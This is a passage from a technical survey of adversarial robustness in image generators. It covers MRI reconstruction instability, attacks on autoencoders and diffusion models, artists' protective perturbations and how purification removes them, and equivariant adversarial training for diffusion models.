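Under this result, adding labels makes a classifier more fragile because there are more boundaries to cross. If all labels are equally common, the formula implies that at least half of the images are within 0.67*L* of another label when there are two labels, 0.36*L* when there are ten and 0.20*L* when there are a thousand. But the theorem depends on its model of the data. Fawzi and colleagues point out that it would also apply to human vision, so if people are robust to small changes, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with many random inputs.

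### The average change per output value

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) argue in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* that larger outputs make a model more robust. They attacked classifiers by searching a generator's latent codes for an image that the classifier mislabelled. When the generator was set to produce a 3 and the classifier labelled the image a 7, one of the two was wrong, and they wanted to explain why it was usually the classifier.

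Their result concerns a linear map *W* with *m* inputs and *n* outputs. They assume that the weights in *W* are random, independent of one another and no larger than *K* in size. The adversary may change each input by at most ε. Then, with probability at least 1 − *p*,

$$\frac{1}{n}\max_{\|\Delta x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\|W\Delta x\|_1 \;\le\; 4\epsilon K\sqrt{\frac{m\,(m\log 2+\log\frac{1}{p})}{n}}\;+\;\epsilon K m$$

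The left side is the largest average change per output that the adversary can cause. The first term on the right falls as the number of outputs grows, and both terms fall as the number of inputs shrinks. A generator usually has few inputs and many outputs, while a classifier has the reverse. Song and colleagues therefore infer that the generator should be more robust.

The bound is always weaker than an elementary limit that does not depend on the number of outputs. With 100 inputs, ε = 0.01, *K* = 1 and *p* = 0.01, each output is a sum of 100 terms no larger than 0.01, so it can never change by more than 1.0. This limit equals the bound's second term, ε*Km*. The right side of the bound appears to improve with more outputs, from about 2.09 for ten to 1.004 for 786,432, but it stays above the limit.

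Adding outputs does reduce the average change if the weights are also as often positive as negative. For example, if each weight is +1 or −1 with equal chance, an adversary facing one output can match the sign of every weight and get the full change of 1.0. With 786,432 outputs, each has its own pattern of signs, and a perturbation that matches one pattern matches only about half the signs in a typical other pattern. The average change falls to about 0.08 and levels off there, because even a mismatched perturbation changes each sum a little.

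This calculation depends on the outputs having unrelated weights. If they all had the same pattern of signs, the adversary would change each one by 1.0, however many there were. Trained generators fall between these cases, because neighbouring pixels tend to change together and a single latent direction may control the lighting or the shape of an object, changing thousands of values together. Song and colleagues extend their argument to trained networks by replacing the network with its local slopes and assuming that those are independent too. They say they have not proved the non-linear case, and the assumption seems least plausible for a generator that has learned the structure of images.

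The bound also limits only the average change. Like PSNR, it can miss serious damage confined to a small patch.

The experiments give the inference some support. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images of each handwritten digit that fooled classifiers with certified defences, and asked five people to label each image. The majority label matched the intended digit for 86.6% of the images that fooled one classifier and 88.8% of those that fooled the other. For images meant to show a 1, the figures were 48.3% and 57.3%. But the researchers searched for images that would make the classifier fail, so the results provide little evidence of how well the generator would withstand an attack on its own output.

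Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, start from a similar hypothesis and build a classifier from a generator. For each possible label, their program searches for the latent code whose image is closest to the input, then returns the label with the best match. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell only from 97.50% to about 96% when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.3. But the attacker had prepared those changes on an ordinary classifier, so the test mostly measured whether the attack transferred. The generator can also produce only a limited range of images, which may also explain the result, because it cannot reproduce the adversarial noise in the input.

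### Causing damage and choosing the result

An adversary who wants any change at all only needs to find the direction in which the output is most sensitive. Producing one chosen image is much harder. For a small perturbation δ, the output is approximately

$$G(x+\delta) \approx G(x) + J\delta$$

where *J* is a table of slopes with one row for each output value and one column for each input value. If the adversary controls a latent code of 100 numbers, *J* has 100 columns, and every reachable change is a mixture of those columns. The adversary can set at most 100 output values independently. The other 786,332 then follow from those choices.

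A target chosen without regard to the generator is therefore almost completely out of reach. If the desired change points in a random direction, the reachable directions account on average for 100 / 786,432, or about 0.013%, of its squared length, so even the best perturbation leaves more than 99.99% of the distance to the target.

Reachable directions also differ in how large a perturbation they require. If the output moves by 4 per unit of input in its most sensitive direction, a change of 2.0 requires a perturbation of length 0.5. In a direction where it moves by only 0.1 per unit, the same change requires a perturbation of length 20.

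By contrast, a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 input values and ten scores, so an adversary has far more numbers to adjust than scores to control. The adversary can raise any chosen score above the rest unless the slopes of the scores are nearly the same. It also has only nine wrong labels to aim for.

The counting argument has three important exceptions. First, it covers only small perturbations. A generator's response is curved, so a large enough change in the code can lead to a completely different picture, provided the generator can produce that picture. It may be able to produce a realistic face but not a random pattern of dots. Second, the adversary may care about only part of the output. A patch of five by five pixels has 75 colour values, fewer than the 100 inputs, and any picture of a kitten might do as well as one specific picture. Third, an adversary who alters a photograph before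 a model edits it may control as many values as the model returns. The number of inputs then doesn't limit the adversary unless the model compresses the photograph into a shorter code along the way.

### Instability in image reconstruction

Medical scanning offers a good test of these arguments, because the output is a large continuous image and there is a right answer. An MRI scanner records frequencies of an image (its Fourier coefficients) instead of the pixels. Recording all of them is slow, so a fast scan records a fraction and a program fills in the rest:

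$$y = Ax + e$$

Here *x* is the true image, *A* selects the recorded frequencies, *e* is noise and *y* is the measurement. Many images fit the same *y*. An established method, total-variation minimisation, picks an image that fits *y* and minimises the total difference between neighbouring pixels. More recent methods train a neural network on pairs of measurements and images. These networks usually return one fixed image for each measurement instead of sampling, so they resemble image generators more in the size of their output than in how they produce it.

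Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six such networks for MRI and CT scans. They could not copy the usual attack on classifiers, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, because a reconstruction has no label. They looked instead for a small perturbation *r* that makes the output move a long way, by maximising

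$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|f(y+Ar)-f(y)\|_2^2-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|r\|_2^2$$

where *f* is the network and λ sets the penalty for a large perturbation.

Barely visible perturbations produced severe errors in several of the networks. In one network for heart scans, the largest perturbation ruined the image so badly that a doctor would have discarded it. The smallest perturbation was more worrying because its errors looked like real anatomy. In a brain scan, a small heart symbol the researchers had added faded away as the perturbation grew. The established methods the researchers used for comparison reconstructed the same perturbed scans well.

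These results count against the idea that having more outputs than inputs makes a network robust, because each network filled in an image from incomplete measurements. Antun and colleagues also found the results surprising because a classifier has to jump from one label to another somewhere, whereas a network that reconstructs images could in principle have learned one of the stable methods that already exist.

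The researchers also found weaknesses that have no clear equivalent in a classifier. One network, trained only on pictures of ellipses, erased letters and card symbols that they had added to a scan. The heart-scan network preserved such details even though it had never seen them in training, so stability in one test did not imply stability in another. Three networks also produced worse images when given more measurements than in training, although extra data should help.

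### The reply and the role of training noise

Antun and colleagues had computed worst-case perturbations only for the networks, and had tested the established methods on perturbations not designed for them. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, therefore attacked both the networks and the established methods. They trained more than 25 networks and, for each method, searched for the measurement error of a given length that did the most damage. Attacking total-variation minimisation took extra work because it is an optimisation procedure with no simple formula for its output. They wrote out its steps in sequence and computed the gradient through all of them.

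The networks tested were at least as robust as total-variation minimisation in every scenario, including real knee scans. For one set of simulated MRI scans, the networks' errors were almost invisible when the perturbation's norm was up to 3% of the measurement vector's norm. Larger perturbations made false ellipses appear, but total-variation minimisation produced the same ellipses from the same perturbed measurements, so they came from the perturbation rather than the network. Worst-case noise harmed both kinds of method much more than random noise did.

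Genzel and colleagues think the earlier networks may have failed because their training data had no noise. In one experiment, they trained the same design with and without random noise added to the measurements. The error of the network trained without noise rose sharply when the adversarial perturbation reached about 15% of the measurement's length, while the network trained with noise stayed stable. Such a simple defence is unusual, since random noise in training does not make image classifiers robust to adversarial perturbations.

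But missing noise cannot be the whole explanation, because Antun and colleagues list white noise in the training data of AUTOMAP, the network from which the heart symbol disappeared. The amount of noise and the network's design may both matter. Genzel and colleagues do not claim that every network is stable, and they have no proof that their attack found the worst perturbation. The attack did find the failure in the network trained without noise, so it is less likely to have been too weak.

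### A small area can matter more than the average

Both the attack and the scores in that study used the Euclidean length of the error, which doesn't depend on where the error falls. For a diagnosis, one false spot can matter more than faint noise across the scan. Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2022), in *Localized adversarial artifacts for compressed sensing MRI*, changed the attack to count only the error inside a disk with a radius of five pixels. They tried 64 disk positions in each 256 × 256 pixel image and kept the one that gave the largest error at any single pixel.

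The attack produced bright isolated spikes and affected total-variation minimisation most. The table gives the approximate ratio of the spike's height in the reconstruction to its height in the perturbation, averaged over 50 simulated images.

| Share of frequencies recorded | Amplification of the spike |
|---|---|
| 11% | 9.4 |
| 17% | 6.0 |
| 32% | 3.1 |

The numbers are close to one divided by the share of frequencies the scanner records. A spike contains every frequency in equal strength, so when the scanner records 17% of them, the recorded part on its own looks like a spike of 17% of the original height. Total-variation minimisation is good at recovering simple images from partial data, and it restores false details as well as true ones. An adversary who adds only the recorded part of a false spike to the measurements therefore gets the whole spike back, about six times (1/0.17) as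 tall as the part added.

The two networks in the comparison amplified the spikes much less once the perturbation exceeded 1% of the measurement's length. Alaifari and colleagues caution that both were trained with added noise, which reduces a network's ability to recover fine detail, so a network trained with less noise might behave differently. The perturbations were also visible as small spikes in the input, except at very low noise levels. Still, the experiment shows that methods other than neural networks can also suffer serious local damage.

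### Limits set by the measurements

Some of the instability comes from the reconstruction problem itself. Suppose two knee images, one with a small tear and one without, are a distance of 10 apart, but the scanner misses most of the frequencies that distinguish them, so their measurements differ by only 0.1. Any method that reconstructs both correctly, whatever the size of its output, must turn a change of 0.1 in its input into a change of 10 in its output, a sensitivity of at least 100. A less sensitive method must get at least one of the images wrong.

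Genzel and colleagues saw the effect when they changed which frequencies the simulated scanner recorded. A pattern of parallel lines covered about 23% of the frequencies, and a star-shaped pattern covered about 17%. The parallel lines recorded more data but gave less robust images, both with a network and with total-variation minimisation, because they missed more of the information about vertical features.

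The theory suggests a trade-off between accuracy and stability. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) cites evidence that networks cannot stably compute highly accurate solutions, even for some linear problems. It also argues that networks can be very robust relative to the noise when the noise is large. These claims are compatible because no method should be expected to recover details much smaller than the noise.

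Medical reviewers have come to treat the risk as one that learned and traditional reconstruction methods share. *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, a 2023 review, reports the findings of Antun and colleagues and later work by Darestani and colleagues, who found that traditional methods are also sensitive to small perturbations. A 2025 review, *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, concludes that no method can be perfectly accurate, perfectly stable and free of invented details at once, and recommends similar caution with learned and conventional ways of speeding up a scan.

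### The same measurements, read as an image and as a label

Genzel and colleagues also compared the two kinds of output directly. They reconstructed handwritten digits of 784 pixels from 300 measurements and passed each reconstruction to a classifier with ten labels. The adversary now chose the measurement error to change the final label. Accuracy stayed almost perfect for small errors and dropped to zero as the errors grew. In the example they show, every reconstructed image was still recognisable as a 9, even when the classifier labelled it as something else.

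The result was the same whether a network or total-variation minimisation had produced the image. In this small test, the 784-value output degraded gradually, while the single label failed outright. The attack targeted the classifier, though, and one aimed at the image would have damaged it more. A hospital that uses software to look for tumours in reconstructed scans would need to test reconstruction and detection together, because a small change in the image can still change the diagnosis.

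## How attacks on image generators are built

An image generator has no label to change, so the attacker must find something other than a classifier's loss to optimise. In one of the first studies of the problem, Kos and colleagues tried three objectives on autoencoders. Each time, a program searched for the altered image *x*′ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\|x'-x\|_2+\mathcal{L}(x')$$

The first term keeps *x*′ close to the original image *x*, and λ sets how much this closeness matters. The second term, 𝓛, is small when the model does what the attacker wants.

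### Three objectives for an autoencoder

The experiments mostly used a VAE-GAN, a variational autoencoder trained with an extra network that tries to tell decoded images from real ones. Training against this network makes the decoded images sharper. Let Enc(*x*) be the latent code of image *x*, and *x̂* the image that the decoder makes from that code.

The first objective brings the label back. The attacker leaves the autoencoder unchanged and trains a small classifier to read the class from the latent code. If *C*(*y*ₜ | *z*) is the probability that this classifier gives to the target class *y*ₜ for a code *z*, the attacker minimises

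$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(x')=-\log C\big(y_t\mid \mathrm{Enc}(x')\big)$$

Adding a classifier that labels images from their codes lets an attacker use every method for attacking classifiers, but the attacker needs labelled images to train it. The added classifier also sometimes assigns high confidence to wrong labels when codes differ from those of ordinary images, which probably explains why many attacks that fooled it did not produce the target digit.

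The second objective is the model's own training loss with one change. The attacker picks a target picture *x*ₜ and measures the reconstruction error against the reconstruction of that picture:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}(x')=H(\hat{x}_t,\hat{x}')+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x')\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here *H* is the cross-entropy between the two reconstructions, and KL measures how far the distribution of codes for *x*′ is from the standard normal distribution *p*(*z*). Because this objective compares reconstructions, the search has to run the decoder at every step.

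The third objective compares only the latent codes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}}(x')=\|\mathrm{Enc}(x_t)-\mathrm{Enc}(x')\|_2$$

If the altered image and the target image have the same code, the decoder produces the same output from both, so the search can leave the decoder out. The search also needs no labels. The attacker can instead aim at the average code of several pictures, for instance to get a digit with a particular slant without having an example of it. But the search needs some kind of target. When Kos and colleagues pushed the code as far as possible from the original, the search usually failed, because the distance can grow without limit.

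### Results on digits, house numbers and faces

On MNIST's handwritten digits, matching the latent code and using the training loss worked about equally well. The attack using an added classifier did worst. It never turned another digit into a recognisable 4, whereas the latent attack with an average code succeeded in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the original digit. For one pair of runs, Kos and colleagues report identical success rates for the latent and training-loss attacks in all 90 combinations of original and target digit. They say this is expected because the target images were the same, but two different losses are very unlikely to agree to the second decimal place, so one table may be a copy of the other.

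The attacks differed more on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. No setting of λ made the classifier attack effective. When the target was a 0, about 85 of 100 outputs from the latent attack were convincing zeros, compared with about 5 from the training-loss attack.

The third collection, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities' faces, which Kos and colleagues reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Faces have no natural classes, so they tried only the two attacks that need no labels and judged the results by eye. Both attacks usually produced the target face. The training-loss attack gave better images with a slightly smaller perturbation (a length of 8.98, against 9.78 for the latent attack). Kos and colleagues describe the latent attack as consistently the best in their summary, but their results on faces are an exception.

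These perturbations were large by the standards of classifier research. The latent attack changed MNIST pixel values by a root-mean-square average of 0.105, which is more than three times the usual limit of 8/255 if the values run from 0 to 1. Random noise of similar size hardly affected the reconstructions, so the direction of the change mattered, as it does for classifiers. A single step of the fast gradient sign method works well on classifiers, but when applied to the training loss here, it changed the class of only 2 out of 100 reconstructed digits in the VAE-GAN and none in the plain autoencoder. The successful attacks ran for 1,000 steps.

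A variational autoencoder draws its latent code at random, but Kos and colleagues avoided this randomness by using the mean of the distribution. When they later tested the same attacks with random codes, most still worked.

### Why one gradient is not enough for a diffusion model

Randomness is harder to avoid with a diffusion model. To edit a photograph, the program typically adds random noise and removes it over many steps. The attacker has to alter the photograph before knowing which noise the program will draw. A gradient computed for one draw gives the change that would disrupt the network's prediction for that noise at that step, but another draw may require the opposite change.

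An attacker could follow the gradient through the whole sequence of denoising steps, but this is usually too expensive. The common alternative is to look at one step at a time and average over both the noise and the step number *t*:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le b}\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\,\big\|\hat\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\varepsilon\big\|_2^2,\qquad z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathrm{Enc}(x+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

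Here *b* is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, ε is the noise the program adds, and ε̂ is the network's prediction of that noise. The attack maximises the model's ordinary training loss. That loss is a poor predictor of how the finished picture will look, but this matters little if the attacker only wants to spoil the picture.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, derived this objective from a definition. An adversarial example for a diffusion model, in their account, is a slightly altered picture that the model considers as improbable as possible:

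$$\delta=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le b}\;p_\theta(x+\delta)$$

Nobody can compute *p*θ(*x*) directly, because it sums over every path from pure noise to the picture *x*. Training instead uses an upper bound on −log *p*θ(*x*), which leads to the noise-prediction loss. AdvDM, the algorithm that Liang and colleagues propose, increases this loss instead of minimizing it as training does.

AdvDM raises the upper bound on −log *p*θ(*x*) that training lowers, which weakens the mathematical argument. A low bound guarantees that −log *p*θ(*x*) is low, and so that the picture is probable, but −log *p*θ(*x*) can still be low when the bound is high. AdvDM is therefore not guaranteed to make a picture improbable, and the evidence for it is experimental.

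At each update, AdvDM draws new noise and a new step number, computes one gradient and moves every pixel value by 1/255 in the direction that raises the loss, keeping the total change to each value within 8/255. All the updates add to the same perturbation, which averages over these random draws. If the gradient for one pixel value is positive in 24 of 40 updates and negative in the other 16, the value ends up 8/255 higher, the maximum allowed. If the signs split evenly, the value ends up roughly where it started.

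### AdvDM and the reversal of roles

Liang and colleagues designed AdvDM to help artists stop others from imitating their work. One way to imitate an artist is textual inversion, which leaves the diffusion model unchanged and uses a handful of pictures to search for a new "word" (a list of numbers that the model treats as a word). Including this word in a prompt makes the model produce the same subject or style. If the artist adds an adversarial perturbation to the pictures before publishing them, the search finds a poor word and the imitations come out distorted.

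An artist who adds a perturbation to a picture to protect it from copying is the adversary in the technical sense, and the copyist wants the model to work normally. Removing the perturbation therefore defends the model, although papers about breaking these protections usually call the copyist the attacker. An adversary who attacks a classifier can normally study the finished model first, but an artist has to publish the picture before the copyist chooses a model and a way of processing the picture, and the copyist can choose any of either.

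In one test, Liang and colleagues altered 100 photographs of aeroplanes in several ways and used textual inversion to generate 1,000 new images from each set. In the table, a high FID means the generated images differ greatly from real aeroplane photographs, so the protection worked. Precision is roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones.

| Perturbation | FID | Precision |
|---|---|---|
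| None | 55.19 | 0.547 |
| Made for an image classifier | 56.89 | 0.306 |
| Diffusion loss without repeated sampling | 164.38 | 0.042 |
| Encoder only | 175.34 | 0.023 |
| AdvDM | 186.05 | 0.037 |

Perturbations made for a classifier barely changed the FID, so attacks do not carry over easily between the two kinds of model. Repeated sampling raised the FID from 164 to 186, a useful gain but much smaller than the gain from attacking the diffusion model at all. The encoder attack did not use the noise or the denoising steps. It only pushed the latent code away from its original value, yet it came close to AdvDM on FID and beat it on precision. Liang and colleagues report that the encoder attack mainly added noise to the background, while AdvDM also damaged shapes and colours.

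More updates made AdvDM stronger and slower. With 10 updates, it took 1.8 seconds per picture and gave an FID of 122.9; with 40, it took 6.3 seconds and gave 186.05; and with 1,000, it took 166.6 seconds and gave 211.88. This comparison overstates the value of averaging because extra updates also give the search more time. With steps of 1/255, 10 updates are barely enough to reach the limit of 8/255.

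### The encoder or the diffusion process

AdvDM's gradient passes through both the encoder and the denoising network, so its success doesn't show which of the two is fragile. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, tested the denoising network alone by attacking diffusion models that have no encoder and add noise directly to the pixels. They used the same loss for models with and without an encoder, edited the attacked pictures with each model, and measured the FID of the results.

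| Model | Works on | FID without attack | FID at 8/255 | FID at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latent codes | 45 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT | Latent codes | 131 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | Pixels | 186 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | Pixels | 85 | 82 | 86 |

The attack badly damaged the output of the latent models but had almost no effect on the pixel models. Two more advanced attacks, including one that followed the gradient through the whole editing process, also failed on pixel models.

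Xue and Chen blame the encoder, which can make a perturbation about ten times larger in the latent code than in the pixels. A pixel model receives the perturbation at its original size, mixed with much larger random noise that the network has learned to remove. Diffusion models usually put pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, where a change of 8/255 becomes about 0.063. At the step where the picture and the noise have equal weight, the noise in each value is typically about 16 times as large as that change.

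That explanation is incomplete, because an attacker can coordinate the changes. When added up along the perturbation's pattern, random noise mostly cancels but the perturbation does not. Over a 256 by 256 colour image, the perturbation's total is about 28 times as large as the noise's. A network that responded to the pattern could therefore still detect it, so the pixel models must also be insensitive to the patterns these attacks found. Xue and Chen leave the reason to future work.

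Xue and Chen's experiment probably made DeepFloyd IF look more robust than it is, because Stage II receives a small copy of the picture as a guide and the attack left this copy unchanged. The search may also have missed effective attacks, as with gradient masking in classifiers, since most of the attacks they tried were designed for latent models. The results are good evidence that the encoder is the easier part to attack, but they don't prove that the diffusion process is robust.

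Liang and colleagues also found that attacking the encoder alone was nearly as effective as AdvDM. Designers of protective tools had already used this weakness. Glaze, the best-known tool for artists, targets the encoder, and Mist adds an encoder term to AdvDM's loss.

### Whether the protection lasts

Early tests of the protections were encouraging. Liang and colleagues found that JPEG compression did little to restore pictures protected by AdvDM. DiffPure, which cleans a picture by adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model, did not make the pictures easier to copy either. But the version of DiffPure they used worked at a low resolution and also spoiled unprotected pictures, so the test gave little evidence of what a better cleaning tool could do.

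IMPRESS, a later cleaning tool, searches for a picture that is close to the protected one and that the autoencoder can reproduce faithfully. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the tool's practical effect as contested. Glaze's developers objected that the evaluation of IMPRESS relied on automated scores, and that the tool did poorly on work by contemporary artists, which the model had hardly seen in training.

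Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) answered both objections with a user study in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They protected 18 pictures by each of five historical and five contemporary artists with Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth, which targets the denoising network. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected pictures, with or without cleaning them first. Raters compared the resulting imitations with ones based on unprotected pictures. They should prefer the imitations based on protected pictures about half the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

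The best single cleaning method relied on a standard image-enlarging program. With it, raters preferred the imitation of protected art in more than 40% of comparisons for the median artist, for all three tools. The average was 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones. Even without cleaning, the figure for Glaze was 30%, while its developers' own evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to small changes in the training script, which an artist cannot control.

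The protections still had a small effect on average, and they worked much better for some artists than for others. Hönig and colleagues also report that choosing the best of four methods for each picture beat imitation of unprotected art, but this compared the best of four attempts with a single attempt. The raters were online workers, because most artists the researchers approached did not want to take part in a study that exposed the tools' limits. Non-artists are still relevant judges because they may buy the art.

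Later work by Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, explains why cleaning is so effective. A classifier leaves the image unchanged when a perturbation made for another classifier fails on it, but a generative model redraws the picture. If the perturbation does not affect that model, the new picture comes out without it, and the copyist can then use that picture with any model, including the one the artist targeted. The researchers tested six protections, including AdvDM and Mist, on 2,100 editing tasks. Their main cleaning tool, which used a different type of model from the one the artist had targeted, reduced the FID of the edited pictures by about 50% to 70%.

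It is less clear which models can remove these protections. In Xue and Chen's tests, AdvDM raised the FID of edited pictures from 166 to 297. Cleaning the pictures with a pixel model lowered it to 161, while cleaning with a latent model left it at 300. They concluded that latent models could not remove the protection, because perturbations carried over from one latent model to another. But in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) removed a range of protections by giving general image models, including newer latent ones, a short instruction to remove noise. A model's similarity to the one the artist targeted therefore seems to matter more than whether it is a latent model.

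Some of the evidence from Pleimling and colleagues is weaker than their title suggests. An automated judge ranked Van Gogh's style among its top three guesses for 1.3% of imitations of him based on pictures protected by Mist. After the pictures were cleaned with FLUX, a latent model, that share rose to 74.6%, but the judge ranked his style first for only 4.1%. They also ran two small user studies of Mist, with 15 and 6 participants. In the first, ratings did not differ significantly between images generated from protected and unprotected pictures even before cleaning, so the study could not show much about how well cleaning works.

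Designers of protections have tried to anticipate the cleaning step. Pleimling and colleagues included their own cleaning model in the search for a perturbation that protects photographs of faces from manipulation. The protection then survived cleaning in only about three of 17 pictures (17%). *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with AntiPure, which targets the cleaning model's handling of fine detail and of the different denoising steps. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) instead describes an attack on an inner layer of the denoising network, and reports better protection than competing methods after blurring, compression and upscaling. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Pleimling and colleagues tested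 these two methods, so it is unclear how well they would hold up against those newer cleaning models.

A better perturbation cannot protect pictures that are already online. Glaze's developers released a new version aimed at the methods in Hönig and colleagues' study, but copyists can still use old copies that carry the earlier protection. Hönig and colleagues consider this disadvantage inherent, because artists must commit to a perturbation that works against tools that do not exist yet. Their argument is a strong reason not to promise artists lasting safety, though protections could still make imitation more expensive or less convenient.

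### Classifier and generator attacks compared

The attacks on generators use much the same search methods as attacks on classifiers, and differ mainly in their objectives and in how they handle randomness. The running times in the table were measured on different hardware, so the times for autoencoders and diffusion models are not directly comparable.

| Attack | Goal | Loss | Randomness | Cost |
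|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on a classifier | A wrong label | Cross-entropy on the label | Random starting point only | One gradient per step |
| Autoencoder, added classifier | An image of a chosen class | Cross-entropy of the added classifier | Avoided by using the mean code | 277 seconds per 1,000 digits; needs labelled images |
| Autoencoder, training loss | A chosen image | Error against the target's reconstruction, plus the penalty on codes | Avoided by using the mean code | 734 seconds per 1,000 digits; runs the decoder at every step |
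| Autoencoder, latent code | A chosen image | Distance to the target's code | Avoided by using the mean code | 236 seconds per 1,000 digits |
| Latent diffusion model, encoder only | Spoiled output | Distance from the original code, maximised | Random starting point only | One gradient per step, through the encoder alone |
| Latent diffusion model, AdvDM | Spoiled output | Error in predicted noise, maximised | New noise and step number at every update | 6.3 seconds per picture for 40 updates |

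## Adversarial training when the output must change with the input

Adversarial training makes a classifier more robust by searching for a harmful perturbation and training the network to give the original label despite it. A diffusion model's network instead estimates the noise in a noisy image. A perturbation changes that noise, so training the network to keep its output the same teaches it to estimate the noise incorrectly.

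### A one-number example

Suppose an image consists of a single value, 0, and the program multiplies the noise by 0.5 before adding it. If the noise is 1.2, the network receives 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. The correct prediction is 1.2, because subtracting 0.5 × 1.2 from the input recovers the clean value.

If an adversary adds 0.3 to the noise, the input becomes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and the correct prediction becomes 1.5. If the network still predicts 1.2, the sampler subtracts only 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.60 and leaves 0.15 of noise in the picture. Training the network to predict 1.2 for both inputs therefore trains it to leave the added noise in.

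A classifier should be invariant to perturbations, but a diffusion model's noise prediction should be equivariant, meaning that it changes in a prescribed way with the input. For example, adding 0.3 to the noise should add 0.3 to the prediction.

*What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?* (2025), the main study on this subject, describes the difference from classifiers as fundamental in an early version. The example suggests that the difference depends on what the network predicts. When the predictions are correct, the estimated clean value is 0 for both inputs, so the estimated picture stays the same. A network that predicted the clean picture directly would therefore have to return the same output for both inputs, much as a classifier does. Most diffusion models predict the noise instead, so their output has to change with the input to keep the estimated picture the same.

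### What happens with the classifier's recipe

Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2026), in *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?*, began by testing invariance. Let *x*ₜ be the noisy image at step *t*, and let *s*ₜ be the noise scale, which was 0.5 in the example. The perturbed version has δ added to its noise:

$$x_t^{\delta}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+s_t(\varepsilon+\delta),\qquad s_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

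They added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\big\|\hat\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\varepsilon\big\|_2^2+\lambda\,\big\|\hat\varepsilon_\theta(x_t^{\delta},t)-\hat\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|_2^2$$

The first term trains the network to predict the noise. The second is zero only if the network's output does not change with δ, and λ sets the weight of this term. On CIFAR-10, a model trained for invariance had an FID of 356.9 over 50,000 generated images, compared with 7.2 for a model trained the ordinary way.

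The researchers could not tell from FID what went wrong, so they also trained models on simpler data. In one experiment, the training examples were points close to a plane in three-dimensional space, so the researchers could check directly whether a generated point was in the right place. The ordinary model learned the plane, but the model trained for invariance generated points away from it. In another experiment, they trained on artificial butterfly images that each had 3,072 values but varied in only 25 independent ways. With noise in these images, the invariant model approached the right distribution only when the researchers weakened the penalty by reducing λ.

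### The equivariance loss

The corrected loss adds δ to the target in the second term:

$$\big\|\hat\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\varepsilon\big\|_2^2+\lambda_t\,\big\|\hat\varepsilon_\theta(x_t^{\delta},t)-\big[\hat\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\delta\big]\big\|_2^2$$

In the one-number example, a network that outputs 1.2 and then 1.5 now has a penalty of zero. One that outputs 1.2 both times has a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09, before weighting. The invariance loss would swap these two penalties.

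The target is the network's own prediction for *x*ₜ, plus δ. Using the true noise plus δ would also make the network equivariant, but Briglia and colleagues compared the two predictions directly so that the output would vary smoothly between neighbouring inputs. They took the idea from TRADES, a form of adversarial training that compares a classifier's outputs on clean and perturbed images.

A fixed bound such as 8/255 would not suit every step, because the input is almost pure noise at the start of sampling and almost a finished picture at the end. The researchers let the bound shrink. With their settings, each value of the noisy image can move by at most

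$$s_t\,|\delta|\;\le\; s_t^2+\tfrac{8}{255}\,u$$

where *u* is a random number between 0.5 and 2. If *u* is 1, the limit is about 1.03 when the input is pure noise, 0.28 when the noise scale is 0.5 and 0.03 near the end. A large perturbation late in the process could make the model blend different pictures and lose their details. The term with *u* stops the limit from reaching zero, so the network still gets some adversarial training on nearly finished pictures.

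For each training image, the program draws the noise, a step number and a value of *u*. It then draws a random δ within the limit and computes the gradient of

$$\big\|\hat\varepsilon_\theta(x_t^{\delta},t)-\hat\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|_2^2$$

to find out how to change the network's prediction more. It moves δ one step in that direction, brings it back inside the limit if necessary, and updates the network's parameters to reduce the corrected loss. A cheaper variant skips the gradient and uses the random δ.

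This search looks for the perturbation δ that changes the prediction most, whereas the training reduces the error in how the prediction changes. In the classifier's min-max formula, the search and the training use the same loss. Even a perfectly equivariant network would change its prediction when δ is added, so a large change is not necessarily a mistake.

Adversarial training took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, but generating an image took no longer. To shorten training on CelebA's photographs of faces, the researchers also tried using the new loss only for the last 100 passes through the data. With noisy training images, this gave an FID of 23.3, compared with 14.54 when they used the loss from the beginning.

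### Corrupted training data and the cost on clean data

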